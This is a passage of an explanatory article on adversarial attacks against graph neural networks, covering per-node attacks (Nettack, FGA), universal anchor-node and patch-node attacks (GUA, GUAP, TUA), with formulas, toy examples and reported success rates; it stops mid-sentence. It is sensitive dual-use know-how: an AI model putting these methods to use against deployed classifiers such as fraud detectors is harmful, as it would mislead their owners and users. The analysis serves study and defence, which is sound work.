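# Universal and instance-specific adversarial perturbations on graphs: what changes when one attack works on many nodes

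## What separates a universal perturbation from one made for a single node?

A graph neural network (GNN) uses the data of a node and the nodes around it to predict something about that node, such as a scientific paper's topic, a protein's role or an online customer's type. An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to a model's input that makes the model give a wrong answer. On a graph, an attacker can add or delete a few links, alter a few features or add a few nodes. Most published attacks on GNNs compute a new change for each node whose label the attacker wants to alter (the victim node), whereas a universal attack computes one change and applies it to many victims.

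### How a graph convolutional network labels a node

In node classification, a model takes a single graph in which a few nodes have labels and predicts the labels of the rest. Its input is an adjacency matrix $A$, where $A_{ij}=1$ if nodes $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise, and a feature matrix $X$, where each row lists one node's attributes. Many graph attacks are tested on Cora, a small citation network. Its nodes are 2,708 papers in seven topics, its links are 5,429 citations, and its features record which of 1,433 vocabulary words each paper contains. The usual training set has only 20 labelled papers per topic.

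The standard model for this task is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced. Its two-layer form is

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat{A}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\hat{A} X W^{(0)}\right) W^{(1)}\right).$$

Here $W^{(0)}$ and $W^{(1)}$ are weights learned in training, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and softmax turns each row into probabilities over the labels. The matrix $\hat{A}$ does the work that is specific to graphs. Kipf and Welling give every node a link to itself, so that $\tilde{A} = A + I$, and then scale each link by the degrees of its two ends:

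$$\hat{A}_{ij} = \frac{\tilde{A}_{ij}}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}_i\,\tilde{d}_j}},$$

where $\tilde{d}_i$ is the number of links at node $i$, counting the self-link. Each multiplication by $\hat{A}$ replaces a node's numbers with a weighted sum over the node and its neighbours, and a link counts for less when its ends have many other links. Two layers mean two rounds of this, so a node's label depends on nodes up to two steps away.

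A graph of five nodes in a row, 1–2–3–4–5, is enough to show how an attack works. Nodes 1 and 2 belong to topic A and have features $(1,0)$, while nodes 3, 4 and 5 belong to topic B and have features $(0,1)$. Both of the GCN's weight matrices are the identity, so the larger of a node's two final scores decides its label. Node 1 scores 0.76 for A and 0.14 for B, and the GCN labels it correctly. The attack then adds the links 1–4 and 1–5, which raises node 1's degree, counting its self-link, from 2 to 4. The weight on its own features drops from 0.50 to 0.25, the weight on node 2 drops from 0.41 to 0.29, and nodes 4 and 5 enter the sum with weights of 0.25 and 0.29. After two rounds, node 1 scores 0.46 for A and 0.62 for B, so its label changes to B even though no node's features have changed.

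A new link adds a misleading neighbour and, through degree normalisation, reduces the weight given to the node's original neighbours. The GCN is vulnerable to this because it relies on homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share a label.

### Attacks before and after training

The five-node example is an evasion attack because it changes the graph given to an already trained model, whose weights stay fixed. A poisoning attack changes the data before training, so the model learns its weights from the altered graph.

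An attacker can change a test image without changing the training set, but this separation is less clear on a graph. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, point out that node classification is usually transductive, meaning that the unlabelled test nodes and their links are already in the graph during training, so changing a test node's links also changes the training data. They conclude that an attack that assumes the model's weights stay fixed is unrealistic in this setting, and they report most of their results after retraining.

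Later work hasn't consistently adopted their view. *Graph Universal Adversarial Attacks* (Zang, Xie and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the first universal attack on node classifiers, targets a trained GCN, and recent attacks on graphs whose nodes carry text also change the data only at test time. Assuming fixed weights is reasonable for a deployed model that its owner seldom retrains, but not for one refitted every time the graph grows. An attack's success rate on a fixed model may differ from its rate on a retrained one.

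### Attacks made for one node

Nettack, by Zügner and his co-authors, is the best-known instance-specific attack. The attacker picks one victim node and a set of nodes whose links and features it may alter. In a direct attack, that set contains only the victim. In an influencer attack, the attacker can't alter the victim and must alter other nodes instead, such as the victim's neighbours. A budget caps the total number of changed links and features.

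Nettack drops the ReLU from the GCN, which leaves a linear surrogate model with scores $\hat{A}^2XW$. For every permitted link flip or single feature change, it computes exactly how far the change would move the victim's margin in the surrogate, which is the score of the highest-scoring wrong label minus that of the original label. It makes the change that increases this margin most, then repeats the process on the altered graph until the budget runs out. It rejects edits that would visibly distort the graph's degree distribution or give a paper a word that is unlikely to appear alongside its existing words.

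The test covered 40 victims in each of five random splits of the data: the ten that the surrogate classified most confidently, the ten it only just got right, and twenty chosen at random. The budget was the victim's degree plus two. On a version of Cora, a GCN retrained on the altered graph labelled 1% of the victims correctly, compared with 90% on the clean graph. Influencer attacks were weaker and left 67% correct. Nettack is still a common baseline for attacks on a designated node. *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025), for instance, compares against a version that changes only features.

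The Fast Gradient Attack (FGA) gets to a similar place by a shorter route. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Gradient Attack on Network Embedding*, train a GCN, write down the loss $L_t$ for the victim $t$ alone, and differentiate it with respect to every entry of the adjacency matrix:

$$g_{ij} = \frac{\partial L_t}{\partial A_{ij}}.$$

A positive $g_{ij}$ means that adding the link $(i,j)$ should increase the victim's loss, and a negative one means that deleting it should. FGA averages $g_{ij}$ and $g_{ji}$ because the links have no direction, and it skips pairs where the change is impossible, such as adding a link that already exists. It changes the pair with the largest remaining gradient, recomputes the gradients, and repeats for a set number of steps. The attacker can limit the changes to the victim's own links, limit them to links elsewhere in the graph, or allow both. Chen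 and colleagues say that rewiring one to six links is typically enough in a network of more than 5,000 links.

Gradients may be unreliable here because a derivative describes an infinitesimally small change, while a link is either present or absent. Zügner and colleagues plotted gradients against the true change in loss and found that sometimes even the signs disagreed. Their gradient baseline, a simpler method than FGA, nearly matched Nettack on the citation networks, but on a dense network of political blogs it left 41% of victims correctly labelled, compared with 6% for Nettack. When Zang and colleagues later ran FGA and Nettack side by side, FGA succeeded on more nodes in the two citation networks and on clearly fewer in the blog network. Gradients do seem unreliable, then, but this matters much more on some graphs than on others.

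Nettack and FGA each optimise a margin or a loss for a single victim node, so they must start a new search for each victim.

### One pattern for most nodes

Write $\hat{l}(A,X,i)$ for the label that the model gives node $i$, and $A \oplus \delta$ for the graph after a set of link changes $\delta$. An instance-specific attack has to make the following true:

$$\text{for most } i \text{ there is some } \delta_i \text{ with } \hat{l}(A\oplus\delta_i, X, i) \neq \hat{l}(A,X,i).$$

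For a universal attack the two quantifiers trade places. If $g(A,i,p)$ is the graph that results from applying a pattern $p$ at node $i$, the attacker needs this:

$$\text{there is some } p \text{ such that, for most } i,\ \hat{l}(g(A,i,p), X, i) \neq \hat{l}(A,X,i).$$

Saying that one perturbation works on many nodes is a stronger claim than saying that each of those nodes has a perturbation that works on it. A pattern that works on 800 nodes supplies a working $\delta_i$ for each of them, so an ideal instance-specific attacker with the same budget and the same permitted edits can never do worse. (A greedy attacker, such as Nettack or FGA, could miss an edit that the pattern contains.) The reverse doesn't follow, because every node might be vulnerable to some perturbation without any single pattern working on many of them. One has to find out by experiment whether such patterns exist.

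In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single, nearly invisible vector $v$ that changes a classifier's label for most natural images when added to them. They required that the perturbation's size, measured by the norm $\|v\|_p$, not exceed a fixed limit $\xi$, and that the probability of $v$ changing the label of a randomly drawn image reach a target set by the attacker. Their algorithm goes through a set of training images one at a time, skipping those whose label the current $v$ already changes. For each remaining image, it finds the smallest addition to $v$ that moves the image across the classifier's decision boundary, updates $v$, and shrinks the result back to the permitted size.

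The perturbations changed between 78% and 94% of labels across six networks on 50,000 ImageNet validation images, none of which were used to compute $v$. No pixel value moved by more than 10. Even a perturbation computed from 500 images, fewer than one per class, changed the labels of more than 30% of unseen images. The altered images were concentrated in a few "dominant" labels. The researchers guess that these labels occupy large regions of the space of images, so moving many different images in the same direction puts them in the same region.

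A year later, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, stopped requiring the perturbation to be invisible. Theirs is a sticker that covers part of a scene. They optimise it to raise the average log-probability of a chosen label over random images, positions, sizes and rotations, so that its effect doesn't depend on what else is in the picture. In their demonstration, a network labelled a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence, and as "toaster" with 99% confidence once the printed sticker lay beside the banana. To work across many images, the patch had to be much larger than the change needed to make a network misclassify one known image, which can be a single pixel when the image is very small.

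In their survey *Recent Advances in Reliable Deep Graph Learning*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) credit Zang's group with the first study of universal perturbations on graphs, from 2020. Its attack reuses nodes already in the graph. The survey also lists one follow-up from the same year, by Dai, Zhu and Luo, which adds a few malicious nodes.

Graphs complicate the idea in a way that images don't. Each image is a separate input, so "add $v$ to it" is a complete instruction. All the nodes of a graph sit in the same input, and the attacker also has to say where the pattern goes. Zang and colleagues answer with a vector $p$ that has one entry per node, equal to 1 for a few chosen anchor nodes and 0 for all others. To attack node $i$, they write $p$ into row $i$ and column $i$ of an otherwise empty matrix $P$ and compute

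$$A' = (\mathbf{1}-P)\circ A + P\circ(\mathbf{1}_0 - A).$$

Here $\circ$ is entry-by-entry multiplication, $\mathbf{1}$ is the all-ones matrix, and $\mathbf{1}_0$ is the all-ones matrix with zeros on the diagonal, which keep a node from gaining a link to itself. Wherever $P$ has a 1, the formula removes the link if it is present and adds it if it is absent, leaving everything else unchanged.

Take the five-node row again, with nodes 4 and 5 as anchors, so that $p=(0,0,0,1,1)$. These are the results for the three remaining nodes:

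| Victim | What $p$ does to its links | Scores (A, B) before | Scores (A, B) after | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node 1 | adds 1–4 and 1–5 | 0.76, 0.14 | 0.46, 0.62 | A becomes B |
| Node 2 | adds 2–4 and 2–5 | 0.73, 0.33 | 0.54, 0.65 | A becomes B |
| Node 3 | deletes 3–4, adds 3–5 | 0.36, 0.69 | 0.36, 0.69 | stays B |

The attacker has reused the same vector $p$ to produce three different altered graphs $A'$, one for each victim. Node 3 also shows where the analogy with images fails. Adding $v$ to a picture shifts a given pixel by the same amount every time, whereas flipping a link adds it if the victim lacks it and removes it if the victim already has it. Node 3 therefore loses one topic-B neighbour and gains another. The sticker is probably a closer analogy, since it is also a fixed object that the attacker chooses where to place.

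In the toy graph, when the attacker adds links 1–4 and 1–5 to change node 1, node 2's scores also move, from 0.73 and 0.33 to 0.47 each, though none of node 2's own links has changed. Zang and colleagues build every $A'$ from the original $A$, one victim at a time, so their success rate excludes such side effects.

### Global attacks, and attacks that work on many models

A global attack also asks for one thing that works on most nodes, and the order of the quantifiers won't tell it apart from a universal one. What differs is the object that stays fixed:

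$$\text{there is some } A^{*} \text{ such that, for most } i,\ \hat{l}(A^{*}, X, i) \neq \hat{l}(A,X,i).$$

Here all victims share one altered graph. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) defines the goal as misclassifying a large fraction of nodes jointly through a single perturbed adjacency matrix, and covers both evasion and poisoning. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) introduced the first poisoning attack of this type on deep node classifiers. The attack alters the training graph to worsen the model's overall performance.

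Success rates mean different things for universal and global attacks. A universal success rate of 80% means that the graph was altered separately for each of 100 target nodes, and the model mislabeled 80 of those targets. A global rate of 80% means that a single altered graph caused the model to mislabel 80 of 100 nodes at once. The universal attacker also gets a new budget for each target, while the global attacker has one budget for the whole graph. Robustness certificates differ in a similar way, since a certificate can cover one prediction by itself or, if it is a collective certificate, many predictions under one shared alteration.

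In this literature, "universal" can also mean that a perturbation fools models other than the one it was computed on. The usage is fairly settled for images, where *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) explains that the word refers to transfer across images "as opposed to models". It is looser for graphs. The FGA paper calls its perturbations universal because changes computed on a GCN also mislead other methods, even though FGA computes them afresh for each node.

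*Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "universal" in the same way for BadGraph, an attack meant to mislead both GNNs and language models on text-attributed graphs, where every node carries text such as a paper's title. For each victim, BadGraph retrieves a shortlist of the nodes least similar to it. A large language model then picks one neighbour to disconnect and one node from the shortlist to link to, and rewrites the victim's text to bring it closer to the new neighbour's topic. BadGraph makes two language-model queries per victim and produces different edits for each one, so it is an instance-specific attack by the quantifier test.

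| Kind of attack | What has to exist | What the attacker reuses | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance-specific | For each node, some edit that changes its label | Nothing | Nettack, by Zügner and colleagues |
| Universal over nodes | One pattern that works at most nodes | The pattern | Anchor nodes, by Zang and colleagues |
| Global | One altered graph in which most nodes get a wrong label | The whole altered graph | Poisoning by meta-learning, by Zügner and Günnemann |
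| "Universal" over models | For each node, some edit that works on most models | The edit, from model to model | BadGraph |

An attack can be universal over both inputs and models. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called their image perturbations "doubly universal" after one computed on VGG-19 changed more than half of the labels on each of the five other networks they tested. Neither property implies the other. BadGraph's edits are meant to transfer to other models but don't work for other nodes. A pattern could also work at nearly every node of one GCN and still fail on a model that combines neighbours differently.

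## How can nodes already in the graph be used against any victim?

In the five-node example, nodes 4 and 5 were easy to pick as anchors by hand. Cora has 2,708 nodes and about $7\times10^{22}$ possible sets of eight anchors, so an attacker can't try them all. Zang and colleagues published a method for finding a good set, the Graph Universal Attack (GUA), at the artificial intelligence conference IJCAI in 2021.

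GUA assumes the attacker knows the weights of a trained GCN and can read the whole graph, including node features. By the categories in *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025), GUA is an evasion attack. It is also a graph modification attack, because it adds no nodes, and a targeted attack, because it attacks one node at a time.

### Flipping a link by a fraction

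For a victim $i$ and any other node $j$, with $p_j=1$ if $j$ is an anchor and 0 otherwise, the matrix formula for the altered graph comes down to

$$A'_{ij} = (1-p_j)\,A_{ij} + p_j\,(1-A_{ij}).$$

In the five-node graph, node 3's row of $A$ is $(0,1,0,1,0)$. Applying the pattern $p=(0,0,0,1,1)$ changes it to $(0,1,0,0,1)$. The entry for node 4 goes from 1 to 0 and the entry for node 5 goes from 0 to 1. The first three entries don't change because $p_j=0$ there.

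Zang and colleagues can't use gradients to search over vectors of zeros and ones, so they let each $p_j$ take any value between 0 and 1 during the search. If $p_4=p_5=0.3$, node 3's link to node 4 weakens to 0.7 and a link to node 5 appears with strength 0.3. The formula's slope with respect to $p_j$ is $1-2A_{ij}$, which is $+1$ for an absent link and $-1$ for a present one, so raising $p_j$ always moves the link towards its opposite state.

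### The smallest change that moves one node

GUA has two nested loops. The inner loop takes a single node and looks for the smallest fractional change that alters its label. Suppose the GCN gives node $i$ the label $c_0$. For every other label $c$, the inner loop computes

$$\Delta f_c = f_{i,c}-f_{i,c_0}, \qquad \Delta w_c = \nabla f_{i,c}-\nabla f_{i,c_0}.$$

The number $\Delta f_c$ is how far label $c$ trails the current label. The vector $\Delta w_c$ shows how quickly each entry of the pattern would close that gap. If the scores were linear in the pattern, the distance to the boundary where $c$ overtakes $c_0$ would be $|\Delta f_c|/\|\Delta w_c\|_2$. GUA picks the label $k$ with the shortest distance and steps straight towards its boundary:

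$$k=\arg\min_{c\neq c_0}\frac{|\Delta f_c|}{\|\Delta w_c\|_2}, \qquad \Delta v = \frac{|\Delta f_k|}{\|\Delta w_k\|_2^2}\,\Delta w_k.$$

In a linear model, this step raises label $k$ relative to $c_0$ by $\Delta v\cdot\Delta w_k=|\Delta f_k|$, which is exactly the gap. A GCN isn't linear, so GUA recomputes the gradients and steps again, up to 20 times, until the label changes.

The formula comes from *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), an attack on image classifiers. *DeepFool*'s repeated steps can end exactly on the boundary, so it multiplies the total change by 1.02 to push the image across. GUA uses the same factor. *DeepFool* is greedy and doesn't guarantee the smallest possible change, but on image networks its changes averaged about a fifth the size of those from the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single gradient step.

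For example, the GCN gives node 1 of the five-node row topic A with a lead of 0.62. The slopes of topic B's score relative to A's are 0.80, 1.13 and 1.19 for the absent links to nodes 3, 4 and 5, and $-0.06$ for the existing link to node 2. Weakening the existing link would therefore slightly help topic A at first. The formula turns these slopes into a first step of 0.15, 0.21 and 0.22 on the absent links and $-0.01$ on the existing one. This step reduces topic A's lead to 0.18 rather than zero, because the new links also change the degrees, which flattens the slopes. A second step reduces the lead to 0.03, and a few short steps then change the label. The pattern's entries for nodes 2 to 5 are then roughly 0.04, 0.26, 0.4 and 0.4.

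None of these entries reaches 0.5. Measuring size by the $L_2$ norm favours small changes to many links, but the attacker needs to change a few links completely. GUA finds those few by combining the changes for many nodes.

GUA's reliance on gradients also limits which models it can attack directly. It has much the same requirements as *The Confidence Trap* (2026), a more recent attack that changes links to miscalibrate a GNN's confidence. That attack needs class probabilities and a model that is differentiable with respect to the adjacency matrix.

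### One pattern from many small changes

The outer loop builds the universal pattern from the nodes in the training set $V_L$:

1. Start with $p=0$, so there are no anchors.
2. Take the next training node and apply the current $p$ to it. If its label already changes, skip it.
3. Otherwise, run the inner loop and add the change it finds to $p$.
4. Project $p$ so that its length is at most a chosen radius $\xi$.
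5. Clip every entry of $p$ to the range from 0 to 1.
6. After the last training node, set entries above 0.5 to 1 and all others to 0.
7. Stop if the rounded pattern changes enough labels. Otherwise, start another pass with this pattern.

The test in the last step is

$$\frac{1}{|V_L|}\sum_{i\in V_L}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\hat l(g(A,i,p),X,i)\neq\hat l(A,X,i)\right]\ \ge\ \delta,$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the label changes and 0 if it doesn't. Zang and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.9 and allow at most 100 passes. They apply the test after rounding because an attacker can't add 0.4 of a citation, and a fractional pattern that changes a node's label may stop working once its small entries become zero.

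If the five-node search visited node 2 right after node 1, node 2 would still get topic A under the fractional links found so far, so the outer loop would add a second change to the first. An entry grows large when the changes for several training nodes all increase it. So a node becomes an anchor because flipping links to it helps against many victims, even if it isn't the best choice for any one of them.

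Most of this procedure comes from the universal attack on images. That algorithm accepts any universal perturbation within the permitted size and, like GUA, doesn't look for the smallest. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that shuffling the training images produced quite different perturbations that all worked. GUA's results also vary between runs, with ten runs on Cora at the same settings producing sets of five to ten anchors.

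Taken literally, GUA's pseudocode is inconsistent. The inner loop starts from a graph that $p$ has already altered, so for a node that is already an anchor, a positive change moves the link back towards its original state. The outer loop then adds that change to $p$ as if it strengthened the flip. This could make the search less efficient, but it doesn't invalidate the success rates, which are measured by applying the finished pattern to real links.

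### Projection and clipping

GUA has no setting for the number of anchors. The attacker controls it indirectly through the radius $\xi$. Zang and colleagues write the projected vector as $\xi p/\|p\|_2$, which shrinks any vector longer than $\xi$ and leaves its direction unchanged. (Applied to a shorter vector, the same formula would stretch it, whereas the projection in the image attack leaves short vectors alone.)

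An entry becomes an anchor only if it exceeds 0.5, so each anchor adds more than $0.5^2=0.25$ to the vector's squared length. The squared length can't exceed $\xi^2$, where $\xi$ is the radius, so there are always fewer than $4\xi^2$ anchors. That means fewer than 36 anchors at a radius of 3, 64 at 4 and 100 at 5. The actual numbers on Cora are far smaller, averaging 4.4, 7.9 and 10.8, probably because much of the vector's length is in entries that rounding removes. An attacker who wants exactly six anchors has to try several radii or several runs.

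Clipping keeps the fractional links meaningful. If $p_j$ were negative, an absent link would get a negative strength and a present one a strength above 1. It also protects the anchors from the projection. Suppose the radius is 4 and $p$ has eight entries of 0.9, which would all round to 1, and eight entries of $-5$. The vector's length is

$$\sqrt{8(0.9)^2+8(5)^2}\approx 14.4,$$

so the projection multiplies everything by about 0.28. The promising entries drop from 0.9 to 0.25, and rounding sets them to zero. The attacker is left with no anchors, no links change, and the success rate is zero. Without the eight negative entries, all eight anchors would survive. When Zang and colleagues ran GUA without clipping, strongly negative entries did reduce the success rate to zero in some runs. Clipping after every update stops such entries from building up.

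### How many anchors an attack needs

Zang and colleagues tested GUA on the citation networks Cora and Citeseer and on Pol.Blogs, a network of political blogs. They computed the anchors from 140 training nodes in Cora, 120 in Citeseer and 121 in Pol.Blogs, then tested them on about 1,000 other nodes in each graph. They ran each setting ten times.

| Dataset | Radius $\xi$ | Average number of anchors | Average success rate |
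|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 3 | 4.4 | 75.60% |
| Cora | 4 | 7.9 | 84.21% |
| Cora | 5 | 10.8 | 83.56% |
| Citeseer | 3 | 3.3 | 63.67% |
| Citeseer | 4 | 7.7 | 77.07% |
| Citeseer | 5 | 13.9 | 80.01% |
| Pol.Blogs | 3 | 2.6 | 17.68% |
| Pol.Blogs | 4 | 5.3 | 22.65% |
| Pol.Blogs | 5 | 10.0 | 30.84% |
| Pol.Blogs | 8 | 26.6 | 43.06% |

More anchors usually change more labels, but each extra anchor adds less. On Citeseer, going from 3.3 to 7.7 anchors raises the success rate by about 13 percentage points, while going from 7.7 to 13.9 adds only 3. With larger radii, the rate levels off at 89.91% on Cora, 84.77% on Citeseer and 52.31% on Pol.Blogs.

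Cora seems to break the pattern, since its success rate dips slightly when the average rises from 7.9 to 10.8 anchors. The individual runs at radius 4 suggest that the dip is noise:

| Anchors in the run | Success rate in each run |
|---|---|
| 5 | 78.0% |
| 6 | 80.5% |
| 7 | 80.9%, 85.0% |
| 8 | 86.6% |
| 9 | 81.3%, 87.4%, 87.5%, 88.0% |
| 10 | 86.9% |

The four runs with nine anchors differ by almost seven points. The standard deviation over all ten runs is about 3.7 points, so the standard error of their average is more than one point, and a dip of 0.65 points means little. For the GCN, only one run, at 80.5%, supports the paper's best-known claim, that six anchors are enough to change more than 80% of labels on Cora. That run shows that such a set exists, but an attacker who runs GUA once can't count on finding it.

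GUA's success also depends heavily on which nodes it picks as anchors, not just how many. Random sets of about the same size as GUA's succeeded on only 22% of nodes on Cora, and random sets of hundreds or even a thousand anchors stayed below 40%.

The attack on Cora uses only eight of the graph's 2,708 nodes as anchors, but it typically adds about twice as many links as the victim already had. The version of Cora in these experiments has 5,278 links, so an average node has 3.9 neighbours. On Citeseer, an average node has 2.8 neighbours and the attack changes 7.7 links. An average blog in Pol.Blogs has 27 neighbours, so even 26.6 anchors only roughly match the links it already has. Zang and colleagues likewise attribute GUA's weaker results on Pol.Blogs to its density. They could have used more anchors there, but kept the set small to make the attack harder to notice.

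### Control of the anchors

The attacker must be able to change the link between every anchor and any potential victim. How realistic this is depends on what a link represents. On a social network, someone who has taken over eight accounts can probably send friend requests from them, though the victim may have to accept. In a citation network, the attacker would have to alter the reference lists of published papers. *The Confidence Trap* gives the example of bank fraud detection, where adding links through fake transactions is easier than altering a customer's recorded age.

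*Multi-Instance Adversarial Attack on GNN-Based Malicious Domain Detection* (2023) describes anchors as nodes whose flipped links are "sufficient" to change the model's output for a victim. That is too strong for GUA, which at radius 4 left about 16% of the tested nodes on Cora and 23% on Citeseer with their original labels. The same paper points out that attackers can also add new nodes to the graph and use them as anchors. On many platforms, registering a new account is easier than taking over an existing one.

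## How can an attacker do the same with nodes it adds?

An attacker would have to hack a social network's servers or a user's device to change a friendship between two existing users. *Fake Node Attacks on Graph Convolutional Networks* (2018) therefore proposed attacking a GCN by adding new nodes. The attack succeeded against single victims 90% of the time on average, but the attacker had to run a new optimisation for each victim.

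This idea has two universal versions. *GUAP* (Zang, Chen and Yuan, 2023) adds a small group of patch nodes and reuses it against every victim. *A Targeted Universal Attack on Graph Convolutional Network* (Dai, Zhu and Luo, 2020) starts from a few existing nodes that the attacker controls and connects fake nodes to them to make the attack more effective.

### A patch of new nodes

GUA takes the graph as given and searches for the best anchors. GUAP, short for Graph Universal Attack Through Adversarial Patching, fixes the anchors in advance and searches for the links they should have. If the attacker adds $m$ patch nodes to a graph of $n$ nodes, the new adjacency and feature matrices are

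$$A_{new}=\begin{bmatrix}A & C\\ C^{T} & B\end{bmatrix},\qquad X_{new}=\begin{bmatrix}X\\ X_{patch}\end{bmatrix}.$$

Block $A$ holds the original links, which never change. Block $C$ holds the links between existing nodes and patch nodes, and $B$ holds the links among patch nodes. On Cora, Zang and colleagues used 29 patch nodes, about 1% of the graph, so $C$ has 78,532 entries and $B$ covers 406 pairs.

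The attack uses the same flip formula as GUA, but the vector $p$ is now always $n$ zeros followed by $m$ ones, so the attacker flips the victim's link to every patch node. This gives a victim with no links to the patch 29 new neighbours. If the victim already has links to some patch nodes, it loses those and gains the rest.

GUAP doesn't optimise the patch nodes' features. It fits a normal distribution to each feature's values in the original data and draws a value for every patch node. Cora's features are zeros and ones, so GUAP turns a draw below 0.5 into 0 and any other draw into 1. If a word appears in a share $p$ of papers, the fitted distribution has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)$, and a patch node gets the word with probability

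$$\frac{1}{2}\left[1-\mathrm{erf}\left(\frac{1/2-p}{\sqrt{2p(1-p)}}\right)\right].$$

Zang and colleagues say this is approximately $p$, which is true only for fairly common words. The formula gives 9% for a word found in 10% of papers, 2% for a word found in 5%, and less than one in a million for a word found in 1%. Most of Cora's 1,433 words are rare, so patch nodes generated this way should contain almost no words.

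### Training the patch's links

GUAP has two aims for each training node $i$. Flipping the node's links to the patch should change its label, and every other node should keep its label. Let $A'_{new}$ be the patched graph after the flip, and write $\ell_j$ and $\ell'_j$ for the labels that the GCN gives node $j$ in the clean graph and in $A'_{new}$. The two aims are then

$$\ell'_i\neq\ell_i\qquad\text{and}\qquad\ell'_j=\ell_j\ \text{ for every other node } j.$$

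The second aim is there because a drop in the model's overall accuracy could alert its owner.

Training starts with no patch links at all and goes through the training nodes one at a time:

1. Flip the node's links to all patch nodes (the "attack" step). If its label changes, flip them back and go to the next node.
2. Otherwise, adjust these links with a *DeepFool* step towards the nearest other label, as in GUA.
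3. Adjust the patch nodes' other links with a gradient step that lowers the model's loss on the remaining training nodes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the node's label changes, up to 30 times.
5. Flip the node's links to the patch back (the "unattack" step).
6. Project each patch node's links to a maximum length and clip them to the range from 0 to 1.

The loss in step 3 is the usual cross-entropy over the labelled nodes $V_L$, without the current victim:

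$$L'=-\sum_{j\in V_L\setminus i}\ \sum_{k}\mathbf{1}\{Y_j=k\}\,\ln f(A'_{new},X_{new})_{jk}.$$

GUAP makes 50 passes through the training nodes. After each pass, it rounds the links to 0 or 1 and measures the success rate. It keeps the patch with the highest rate.

Attack and unattack are the same operation, because flipping a link twice restores it. Suppose the victim is linked only to the second of three patch nodes, so its entries are $(0,1,0)$. The attack turns them into $(1,0,1)$. If training then weakens the last link to 0.7, the unattack step turns $(1,0,0.7)$ into $(0,1,0.3)$. Weakening the link in the attacked graph has therefore strengthened it in the unattacked graph. GUA's pseudocode leaves out this conversion, so its updates can push an anchor's link in the wrong direction.

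Step 2 changes only the current victim's links, so it can help against later victims only indirectly. In the example, the victim now has a link of strength 0.3 to the third patch node. If further updates raise its strength above 0.5, the link becomes permanent, and any node the attacker later connects to that patch node receives the earlier victim's features from two steps away. The nearly empty patch nodes probably work this way, passing on features from the existing nodes linked to them.

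GUAP enforces the second aim only loosely. Step 3 lowers the loss on labelled nodes without requiring each label to stay the same, and the loop stops once the victim's label changes, regardless of the effect on other nodes. GUAP also chooses the final patch without considering accuracy. Even so, accuracy on Cora fell by only 0.11 percentage points, or about one test node in a thousand.

### Links matter more than the particular features

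Zang and colleagues took the attack apart by removing or replacing one component at a time. These are their results on Cora with 29 patch nodes, or 29 anchors for GUA:

| Version of the attack | Success rate | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GUAP in full | 91.42% | −0.11 |
| No trained links | 28.34% | −0.01 |
| Random links, about as many as GUAP has | 58.27% | −0.79 |
| Random links, each present with probability 0.5 | 68.81% | −46.03 |
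| Trained links, new random features | 91.41% | −0.02 |
| GUA | 86.48% | −0.07 |

Connecting the victim to 29 added nodes that have no other neighbours changes only 28% of labels. Giving these nodes random links adds 30 percentage points, and training the links adds another 33, so the links account for most of the attack's success.

Replacing the features after training makes almost no difference, and Zang and colleagues conclude that features matter much less than links. But the new features come from the same distribution as the old ones, and if both sets are nearly empty, the patch has hardly changed. The experiment shows only that GUAP doesn't depend on one particular random draw of features. It doesn't test what carefully chosen features could do.

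The denser random patch does badly on both aims. Zang and colleagues attribute the 46-point loss of accuracy to the growing influence of random links in every node's neighbourhood, and a rough calculation supports this explanation. Each patch node links to about 1,354 nodes, half of Cora, so an average paper has 14.5 patch neighbours and 3.9 original ones. Each patch node collects features from about half the graph and passes them on, so every paper receives much the same mixture. In a linear GCN with these average degrees, the mixture has more than ten times the weight of a paper's own neighbourhood after two rounds.

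Its success rate of 69% is also misleading. An average victim already has links to half of the patch's 29 nodes, so flipping all 29 connections removes about as many links as it adds. GUAP counts a success whenever the victim's label differs from its label in the clean graph, which has no patch. But accuracy fell by 46 points, so at least 46 in every 100 test nodes lost a correct label without being the victim. Many of the "successes" probably come from the patch's presence rather than the flip.

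GUAP's advantage over GUA in the same table, about five points, may not be reliable. Zhu (2024), in *Multifaceted Anchor Nodes Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, reran both attacks on Cora with the published code, using 20% of the nodes for training and the other 80% as victims:

| Anchors or patch nodes | GUA | GUAP |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.37% | 75.32% |
| 10 | 85.75% | 86.20% |
| 20 | 88.83% | 89.25% |
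| 40 | 89.96% | 90.25% |

With ten or more nodes, GUAP leads GUA by less than half a point. On a Facebook network where users have 44 links on average, 20 patch nodes changed only 29% of labels, compared with 27% for 20 GUA anchors. Zhu's results suggest that adding new nodes works about as well as using existing ones, and that both are weaker on dense graphs. If so, the reason to prefer GUAP would be the access it requires.

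### Fake nodes two steps from the victim

The targeted universal attack (TUA) of Dai and colleagues is meant to give every victim the same wrong label, which the attacker chooses in advance. The attacker controls a few existing nodes of that target class, uses them as anchors, and connects two fake nodes to each one. The fake nodes' features are all zero at first. To attack a victim, the attacker links it to the anchors, which puts the fake nodes two steps away. A two-layer GCN uses features from nodes up to that distance, so the fake nodes' features affect the victim's label.

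TUA optimises only these features. It picks a set $V_T$ of helper nodes ("ancillary nodes" in the paper) from outside the target class and calculates what would happen if each were linked to the anchors. For a helper node $v$, with target class $c_A$ and current predicted label $c_v$, the score is

$$\mathcal{F}(v)=f_{v,c_A}-f_{v,c_v},$$

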